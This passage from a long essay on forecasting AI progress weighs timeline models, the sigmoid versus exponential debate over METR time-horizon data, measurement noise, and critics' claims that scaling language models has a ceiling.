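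In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, to make the forecast less dependent on time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until spring 2028.

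All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for each, and the AI Futures Project admits they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

In their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher, the later of the two milestones, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors,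 although they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, objects that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters and is much too sensitive to one of them. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. In it, the share of AI research that AI can do, f, rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. People do the rest and are the bottleneck, so AI multiplies the output of a given number of researchers by 1/(1 − f). The multiplier is 2x when AI can do half the work and 100x when it can do 99%.

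Kwa assumes compute growth slows, from 2.6x a year until 2029 to 2x in 2030 and steadily less after that. His median date for 99% automation is still 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

He also says that progress would hit a wall only if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a breakthrough in how AI systems are built, and companies ran out of new things worth spending money on. Anyone who predicts a plateau could argue for each of these conditions. His confidence about 2036 deserves some caution, because he spent about 15 hours on the model and based many of its values on educated guesses. He also says he probably can't test it on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

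### Have explicit models forecast better?

The best-known input model is Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when somebody could afford it, allowing for better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

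Alexander has since revisited the report and thinks that most of its inputs held up but that one, the rate of algorithmic progress, made the result wrong. Cotra took it from the only study at the time, which found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved about every 16 months, and she rounded the figure down.

A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7x a year, compared with 3x in the worked example. Compounded over six years, efficiency grows about 23x at the first rate and about 730x at the second, so a forecast can be wrong by decades even when nearly all its inputs are right.

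The bad input may not fully explain the error in Cotra's forecast. When she later shortened the forecast, she listed about five reasons, and none of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster. So in 2020, other reasonable versions of her model would have given earlier dates. A less flattering possible explanation is that forecasters settle on inputs that give a respectable answer. Alexander finds that unlikely in Cotra's case, since she had only one study to rely on.

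Tom Davidson's later model had a similar problem. With his original settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, but compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs.

People with excellent forecasting records have also disagreed sharply about the inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). Rose Hadshar and the institute then put the tournament's forecasts into an input model by the research group Epoch AI, in place of Epoch's own figures:

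| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on the largest training runs | 34–91% a year | 6–11% a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5x a year | 1.2–1.6x a year |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 |

Spending growth accounted for more of the 29-year gap than any other input. Spending takes 26 years to grow 15-fold at 11% a year, but only about four years at 91%.

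The superforecasters expected slow growth. Some pointed out that the cost of the largest training runs had been flat for a few years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that text to train on was running short. Others argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the need to spend.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the superforecasters. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and Epoch drew on later research. The two sets of ranges also cover different periods and levels of confidence. Still, the superforecasters considered the sort of inputs a modeller would want them to, and they expected less growth than Epoch got by extrapolating the recent past.

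Hadshar also found that the superforecasters' conclusions didn't match their inputs. With their inputs, Epoch's model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. They may have had good reasons to reject the model, such as expecting slow adoption of AI across the economy, but their direct answer doesn't follow from their views on compute and algorithms alone.

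Explicit models may suit some questions better than others. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, because there is a trend to extend, but badly for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he would rather ask what resources they require, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of compute and data is enough.

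If he is right, the better method depends on the threshold. METR's trend is a reasonable place to start for longer software tasks. But when a danger depends on an ability AI doesn't have yet, there is no trend to extrapolate, so a forecaster has little choice but to reason about what that ability would require.

### Obstacles and hidden guesses

Listing what drives AI progress can lead a forecaster to underestimate how much more is possible. The forecaster may be right that every current driver has a limit but wrong to conclude that progress will stall, because when one driver runs out, people look for another. A forecast based on the list includes today's obstacles but leaves out methods that haven't been invented yet.

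This has happened in AI several times. Companies first scaled up training on text, then training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and then the time a system spends working on each problem. METR notes that one or two more such dimensions could be enough to keep progress going. A forecasting model from 2020 that included only the first would have left out much of what happened next.

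But a replacement driver may not always appear in time. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, until its growth rate peaked in the 1960s because people chose to have fewer children. A demographer who studied family size could have predicted this sooner than someone who extended the curve. A sensible modeller might therefore include an allowance for unknown drivers, based on how often new ones have appeared. That allowance would be a guess, but so would leaving it out, which assumes that no new drivers will appear.

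A guess can also be hard to notice in a detailed model. Erdil estimates the chance that researchers will find algorithms as good as the brain's by 2030. He assumes that the search will take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, his upper limit for what evolution could have used, and that companies have used up to 10³⁰ so far, which leaves 15 factors of ten. He expects the search to cover three of them by 2030, and since he treats each as equally likely to be the one that succeeds, he gets 20%. He then halves this to 10% to account for uncertainty about the model. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely, and nobody knows whether that is true.

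The guesses in larger models are harder to find, even for the people who made them. When the AI Futures Project replaced its first model in December 2025, its central date for a superhuman coder (a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research. The old model had a bug in that estimate, and its authors hadn't noticed that it also assumed software never gets harder to improve.

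Eleven months later, new evidence led the group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 again. The crude model, despite its errors, had given a date closer to the group's current forecast than the corrected model did. This shows that making a model more careful needn't make its date more accurate. It doesn't necessarily mean the correction was a mistake, since 2027 may turn out to be far too early.

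### What a wrong model is still good for

We can check the inputs to a model long before we can check its conclusion. Nobody can yet say whether Cotra's forecast of 2050 was wrong, but people could measure algorithmic progress and find that her estimate of it was too low. Likewise, if someone predicts a plateau because they expect spending on compute to stall by 2028, we can check by then whether it has stalled, whatever happens to AI capabilities.

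A detailed scenario also makes predictions that can be checked early, whereas a bare forecast of "superintelligence in 2027" does not. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

People can also use an explicit model to find out what they disagree about. Epoch's and the superforecasters' forecasts for transformative AI were 29 years apart, largely because they expected company spending to grow at different rates, which is a narrower question with a public record. Kwa, like Whitfill and colleagues, expects compute growth to slow, and they differ mainly over whether AI labour can make up for it. Companies could test this by keeping the compute for experiments the same and measuring how much faster their algorithms improve when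 AI does more of the work.

Whitfill and colleagues have put their model online as a tool that converts any projection of compute into a projection of time horizons. Someone who expects a plateau could enter the slowdown they expect and see how long it delays the threshold. In that model, the horizon eventually passes a working month if compute keeps growing at any steady rate, however low, so someone who still expects a plateau has to say which of the model's assumptions they reject.

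## The view that the curve may already be bending

Someone who expects a plateau wouldn't need a model of chips and algorithms if measurements already showed progress levelling off. Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School, argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. Their curve is the Wharton curve that Alexander's essay presents as a cautionary example.

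They write that data alone can't rule out either outcome, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, since governments and people choosing careers already rely on it.

Ge and colleagues got their inflection date of June 2025 by fitting a sigmoid to the 50% time horizons of the 15 AI systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's researchers had also tried a sigmoid in their original paper and, according to Ge and colleagues, put its inflection far in the future. A few more months of data and a different fitting method moved it into the past.

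### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The main evidence for the sigmoid is how closely it fits the measured horizons of the 15 systems. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps, in minutes, between the curve and the measurements) is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This means the sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

But METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, not an exponential to the horizons in minutes, so its fit measures errors in doublings. Suppose a curve predicts twice the measured horizon for both GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes). Each error is one doubling, but in minutes the errors are about 4 and 137, and after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost 1,200 times as much.

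A curve fitted to minutes therefore has to pass close to the last few points, while the rest barely affect it. Only six of the 15 systems came out after November 2024, and those six largely determine where the sigmoid bends and dominate the score. The exponential's squared errors add up to about 5,100, a total that a 71-minute miss on one system could produce.

Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better than fitting the horizons in minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. An uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction is a few minutes for GPT-4 and many hours for the newest systems. Minimizing squared errors in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the horizons that METR knows least precisely.

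Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate exponential model, with a second exponential for reasoning. METR's curve is a special case of this model, so the model could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875, about eight times as high, because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to horizons in minutes. The errors are therefore little help in judging which shape is right. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors across such different fits isn't fair. They also point out that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

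Their conclusion also allows for linear growth, which would be almost as reassuring as a ceiling. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, according to Lee. Over the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon grew by about 12 minutes a month. At that pace, AI would need nearly 70 more years to reach a horizon of one working month.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

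The second model in the paper is more interesting, because it offers a cause. It splits the horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is base ability, which comes mostly from training larger systems on more data, and r is skill at reasoning through a problem, which counts only for systems trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the two γs set how much each contributes.

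When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, they estimated that the inflection for base ability fell on 21 November 2024, about two months after the first reasoning model appeared. They put the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, which was still four months away when they wrote. On their account, larger training runs drove progress until they became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. The apparent exponential would then be two S-curves, with the second starting as the first levels off.

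They also prove a theorem about products of this kind. In it, σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1, x is time, and k is the number of components, whose inflections are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Suppose there are three components and each doubles once a year at first. Their product doubles three times a year until the first component flattens, twice a year until the second does, and once a year until the third does. The theorem implies that the product can double at most twice more after the last component passes its inflection point.

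Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in 2024 rather than slowing in steps. The two-part model can account for this because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning systems appear, and then its growth adds to that of base ability. The theorem applies more narrowly because it assumes that all components are present from the start.

If the two-part model is right, forecasts of AI progress depend on whether another part as large as reasoning will arrive. Ge and colleagues say that answering this requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it to others. They also say the assumption that the parts multiply still needs testing.

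If each new component can multiply horizons by 32, which is five doublings, then anyone who expects horizons to keep doubling every four months must expect a new component of that size every 20 months. But getting from 16 hours to a working month takes only a factor of 10.4, less than one component would provide. Someone who expects a plateau below a working month therefore has to believe that not even one more such component will arrive in time to follow reasoning.

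### What the next systems did

The single sigmoid implies a ceiling near four hours. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon above that ceiling, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The paper's data stop one system earlier. The new result did not settle whether the ceiling is real, though, because its error range ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

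Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, from the 170 used in the paper to 228, so this result is less clear a refutation than it looks. GPT-5's horizon is about three hours on the newer tasks, compared with 137 minutes on the old ones, so a four-hour ceiling on the old tasks corresponds to a little over five hours on the new ones.

An analysis by METR shows that the 12-hour figure is also uncertain. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

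Measurements of how long people take on the tasks are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest measured times are therefore probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. A rough correction, using only the private tasks, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number, since the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to a reduction of more than half.

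The formula can also give a better system a shorter time horizon near the upper limit of the task suite. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted success curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Opus 4.6's result alone was not enough to refute the ceiling, because the low end of METR's published range for the model was 5 hours, roughly where the converted ceiling lies.

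The May result for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of that range is well above five hours. The single sigmoid could still fit if METR's harshest corrections were applied to the lowest figure in the range, but only by assuming that every source of error ran in the same direction. The straight line's predictions were also too low, at about 3½ hours for February and less than 4½ for May.

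These results don't refute the two-part model. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so no earlier result could favour one over the other. Opus 4.6 was more than twice as good as either forecast, even after allowing for the change of tasks.

The two forecasts diverge after July. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, they would have reached about six hours by June 2026. In the two-part model, reasoning reaches its inflection point that month, so it can double about once more, and base ability can also grow a little. That implies a ceiling of very roughly 12 to 14 hours on the old tasks, or 16 to 18 on the newer ones. Mythos Preview's horizon is consistent with that ceiling.

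METR's November 2026 update does not seem to show the curve bending. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report says the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is around 40 hours, which is more than twice the ceiling of the two-part model. Either that model has failed as well, or AI has already gained a third component.

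This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The figures are second-hand, and METR has changed its tasks again. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. When METR checked earlier estimates against people's actual times, it judged that 80% were within a factor of four. An error of that size is two doublings, so a task estimated at 40 hours might really take 10. Many such errors in the same direction would be needed to bring the best systems back under the ceiling, but outsiders can't yet rule that out.

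A defender of the two-part model could also add a component each time horizons exceeded its forecast, so no result would ever count against it. Testing the idea requires stating in advance how many components there are and when each will flatten. Ge and colleagues did this for two components and asked readers to check the forecasts as new data came in.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

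The curve may still have a ceiling even though one sigmoid failed. METR's data could look much as they do now even if that ceiling were fairly close.

Compare a logistic curve h, with ceiling C, to the exponential E that it resembles at the start. With u standing for k(t − t₀), the logistic is C/(1 + e^(−u)) and the exponential is C × e^u. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(1 + e^u), and this is the same as 1 − h/C. So

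h = E × (1 − h/C)

The logistic falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has already reached. If horizons double every four months at first, the shortfall develops like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Distance behind the exponential | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 doublings | about 13 months before the inflection |
| 25% | 0.4 doublings | 6 months before |
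| 50% | 1 doubling | at the inflection |
| 75% | 2 doublings | 6 months after |
| 90% | 3.3 doublings | about 13 months after |

To notice the ceiling a year before the inflection, a forecaster would have to detect a shortfall of about 0.15 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is equivalent to the best AI system coming out 18 days late. Companies move their release dates by more than that for many reasons.

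The measurements are far too coarse to reveal a small shortfall from the exponential. METR's range for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings. Even if we knew the exponential exactly, a single result with that much uncertainty could reveal a shortfall only once the curve had reached about 60% of its ceiling, which is past the inflection point. In practice we have to estimate the exponential from the same data, which makes a small shortfall even harder to detect.

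Measuring more systems is of limited help because they all attempt the same tasks. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, it will overestimate the horizon of every system that can do them. Adding or removing a single task could also have changed the result for Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to something like 8 or 20, Joel Becker of METR told Lee.

Better data might not solve the problem either. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied a similar question by fitting a standard model of infection, extended to include lockdowns, to COVID-19 data from Spain. While cases were still growing, they couldn't tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to bring one about. A wide range of futures fitted the data equally well, and these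 futures diverged very quickly. The same thing happened with artificial data that contained no errors.

Alexander's epidemic example therefore needs a caveat, because even when the mechanism is known, small differences in the rates lead to very different peaks. Castro and colleagues recommend giving probabilities for several outcomes instead of one date for the turning point, and this seems right for AI too.

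A ceiling is much easier to recognise after the inflection. About a year later, the logistic in the table is more than three doublings behind the exponential, a gap that would show despite METR's wide error ranges. An inflection in June 2025 should therefore have been obvious by the summer of 2026, and it wasn't, but one in the autumn of 2026 might not become obvious until late 2027.

### What the vertical axis measures

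Whether a curve bends also depends on the chart's scale. A horizon that grows by 12 minutes every month is a straight line on a chart with evenly spaced minutes, but it flattens steadily on a chart where each step up is a doubling.

Another reason to prefer METR's logarithmic fit to a fit in raw minutes is that minutes are an odd measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours on METR's newer tasks, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, has one of about twelve. Few people would accept that this step was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, yet it was if progress is counted in minutes. The step is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

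The reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, showed that doublings of human time still add uneven amounts of difficulty. They worked out each task's difficulty from how often each system passed it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. METR's formula relates the two with a straight line, which assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a single curve for all systems, which could take any rising shape, and used it to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curve did better than the best of METR's straight-line versions on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's scores, mostly because it described systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes more accurately.

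The nearly flat stretch they found, from 2 to 30 minutes, can make the curve bend even when ability improves steadily. A small gain in ability can take a system across most of that range, so its horizon jumps. After that, the same gain lengthens the horizon much less. The leading systems crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 at the end of 2024, with a horizon of about 40. Someone who took the task lengths literally could conclude that AI advanced rapidly in those two years and then slowed down, even if ability grew at a constant rate throughout.

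METR's published horizons mostly avoid this, by luck. METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat stretch, so its horizons follow the systems' general ability more closely than the length of task they can really do. When Fithian and Nguyen put their own ability scores on METR's scale, the two sets of numbers were almost identical. Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential trend, so their reanalysis doesn't support the claim that the curve was bending in 2025. It suggests reading METR's chart as a record of ability on METR's tasks, with hours as a convenient label.

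The claim that progress has sped up since 2024 has a similar problem. METR's shortest tasks take a single step, such as looking up one fact, while its longer tasks take many. Suppose one system gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%. They would perform almost equally well on a single step, but on a 50-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the first would succeed 36% of the time and the second 61%. A constant rate of improvement per step could therefore look like an acceleration once the best systems had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. Nobody has shown that this explains the change in 2024, but it is consistent with METR's chart.

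Nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks used to end. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue for longer tasks. Ability might keep growing at the rate that now doubles the horizon every four months. If each further doubling of task length then adds only half as much difficulty as before, the horizon will double every two months. If it adds twice as much, the horizon will double every eight months. The chart would show a speed-up in the first case and a slowdown in the second, even though AI was improving at the same rate in both. For the same reason, the fall in METR's doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 on a new set of longer tasks is no evidence that AI is improving faster.

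Other scales have the same problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a benchmark figure behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Calling this "twice as fast" assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress, but the amount depends on the formula that combines the benchmarks.

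The interval does exclude a slowdown on that index, so it counts against the view that progress was already bending at Anthropic. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports the view that progress is bending, finding that horizons on OpenAI's real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would imply.

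A complete stop is easier to establish than a bend. If new systems do no better than old ones on tasks hard enough to tell them apart, progress stops whether the chart measures it in minutes, doublings or ability scores. A threshold is also more reliable when it names actual tasks, because whether a system completes a given set of month-long software projects half the time doesn't depend on the chart's units.

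## The view that present methods have a ceiling

METR's results show no sign of a complete stop, but some well-known researchers expect one because of how today's AI systems work. Nearly all of these systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power and data. These researchers think that scaling is ceasing to produce worthwhile improvements, or that it can never provide some of the abilities people have.

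### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and worked at Meta until 2025. Before he left, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

LeCun thinks language models lack a good world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict the effects of an action. Text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching. That early learning might explain why people need so little practice at some skills. As Transformer points out, a learner in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised driving. If LeCun is right, language models will keep failing at physical tasks and at planning in unfamiliar situations, however large they get.

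In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument. Suppose that each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course for good. Then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. Models should therefore be unable to complete long pieces of work.

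Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that AI still lacks reliability. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, meaning software that follows exact rules, rather than to larger models. A code interpreter, for example, runs a program that the model has written and returns the exact result. Such tools help most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Marcus expects AI to do much worse at tasks where a computer can't check the answer, such as sensibly discussing a film that nobody has seen before. He also forecast that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid online work an AI system can do.

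The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that making models bigger brings diminishing returns. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), which Claude wrote, according to the article's disclosure, summarises her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Its main example is Falcon 180B, a leading open model of 2023. A year later, Llama 3 8B outscored it with about 1/22 as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). If size matters less and less, companies that keep building larger models will get little for their money.

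Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University publishes every five years. In the November 2026 edition, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects the next phase to be driven by smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

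Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that present methods are limited in scientific creativity. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. These implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, which eventually led to radio. According to the essay, an AI system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without ever finding radio. On this view, AI will keep getting better at prediction within existing theories but won't replace them with new ones.

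LeCun claims that language models can't represent the world properly, a problem that no amount of spending would fix. Hooker and the AI100 panel claim instead that scaling costs too much. If they're right, progress will slow until somebody finds a cheaper way to get the same result.

### From a ceiling to a stall

To conclude that AI will stall below a dangerous threshold, a critic has to establish all of the following:

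- language models have a ceiling on some ability;
- the ceiling is low enough to keep AI below the threshold;
- nobody finds a successor that gets past the ceiling in time.

A critic who is 80% sure of each of these three claims, given the ones before it, should be only 51% sure of a stall. Most of the evidence critics offer concerns whether a ceiling exists.

LeCun's remark, for example, is about whether scaling can produce human-level AI. He could be right even if a new method takes AI past human level, or if language models become dangerous without reaching it.

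Hooker's example even counts against a stall. Llama 3 8B has about a twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so it needed roughly a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold saving in one year is still very fast progress. In input models, this kind of algorithmic progress is growth in effective compute. A company can use it to train a better model even if it can't afford a bigger one.

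The AI100 panel doesn't predict a stall either. It thinks the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the pace holds, according to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026). Stanford's other regular report, the AI Index, describes AI capability as accelerating rather than plateauing, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The two reports are compatible because the AI100 panel says that one way of making progress is getting harder, while the AI Index measures how much progress companies made by all methods.

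### Have the predicted failures happened?

Time horizons provide a test of LeCun's formula on long tasks. An AI system can easily write 100,000 tokens during a task that takes a person many hours. Under the formula, an even chance of completing such a task requires an error rate of about seven fatal errors per million tokens. That rate would be remarkably low, yet the best systems now complete such tasks about half the time.

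The formula is correct, but it assumes that the system can't recover from a mistake. A programming system can run its code, detect failures and try again. If it corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, e falls a hundredfold. LeCun was right that errors would ruin long answers unless something corrected them, but his argument gives no reason to expect a ceiling once systems can correct themselves.

Experts have also misjudged which abilities language models would acquire. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article on AI100, says a 2021 report, apparently AI100's previous edition, predicted that AI would struggle with common-sense reasoning. Systems such as ChatGPT then proved that prediction wrong. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 2026 panel, says nobody foresaw how well language models would do.

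The ARC-AGI tests address LeCun's concern about unfamiliar situations more directly. They are meant to be easy for people but impossible for a system to solve by recalling its training data. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of them.

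| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't solve new puzzles of these kinds. Anyone who took the early scores as evidence of a permanent limit was proved wrong within about a year on the first test and six months on the second.

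A critic can reply that these results came from tools and special training. The objection has some merit, because the software around a model can greatly affect its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to connect models to the games, so this score can be compared with those of other systems. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation tested it with features OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game.

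Special training is harder to rule out. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for scoring, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but a company that knows the format can train its models on thousands of similar games. The timing fits this explanation. In March 2026 the best systems were doing well on ARC-AGI-2, but that skill barely helped them on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later a new model could play most of the games.

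One explanation is that much of the learning happens at the company, between one model and the next, and relatively little happens while the system is in use. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that today's models are better than the average person at many office tasks but have zero ability to learn on the fly. That can't be quite right, because a system that wins an unfamiliar game has learned its rules while playing. But the weights of a released model (the parameters that store what it learned in training) normally stay fixed, so it doesn't build up skill over months on the job as a new employee does. The ARC-AGI results don't show that models have overcome this limitation, but they do suggest that companies can sometimes make up for it within months, once they know which ability to train.

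### Whether it is still the same trend

Marcus says the gains from symbolic tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rule-based software, but don't prove that language models can scale for ever. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten agrees that language models have intrinsic limits but thinks today's AI systems are no longer just language models. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay from Second Thoughts, attributes an earlier gain, the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1, to a new training approach rather than greater scale.

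So language models trained only to predict text may have a ceiling, and AI may already have passed it by using other methods. For someone worried about danger, the trend continues as long as the best available system, including its tools, keeps improving on the stated measure, even if the methods change. An AI that can break into a hospital's network is no less dangerous to the hospital if it uses a code interpreter for part of the work.

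The method does matter for predicting future progress. A reader of Marcus's essay suggests that if tools produced much of the recent gain, progress should slow once models use them about as well as they can. If each new method sustains the trend for only a few years, as in the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, predicting that the trend will continue means assuming that more methods will be invented.

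People on both sides can protect their theory by deciding how to classify results after seeing them. A critic can credit every success to the tools and blame every failure on the language model. An optimist can call each new invention "scaling" once it works. Marcus avoids this with his Remote Labor Index forecast, which covers the whole system, including its tools. A score well above 20% would count against him even if the tools were responsible for it.

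### How low the ceiling would have to be

Human-level intelligence is a natural target for a scientist like LeCun, but companies and governments don't use it as their threshold for danger. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel finds AI systems have already discovered serious security flaws in code. A system that can do this is useful to an attacker even if it can't drive a car or follow the plot of a film.

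Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doesn't expect language models to transform the world, now regrets describing this as a "plateau". In June 2026 he compared language models to chess engines. Each version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the one before, with no sign of levelling off, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess engine would appear to level off at 50%.

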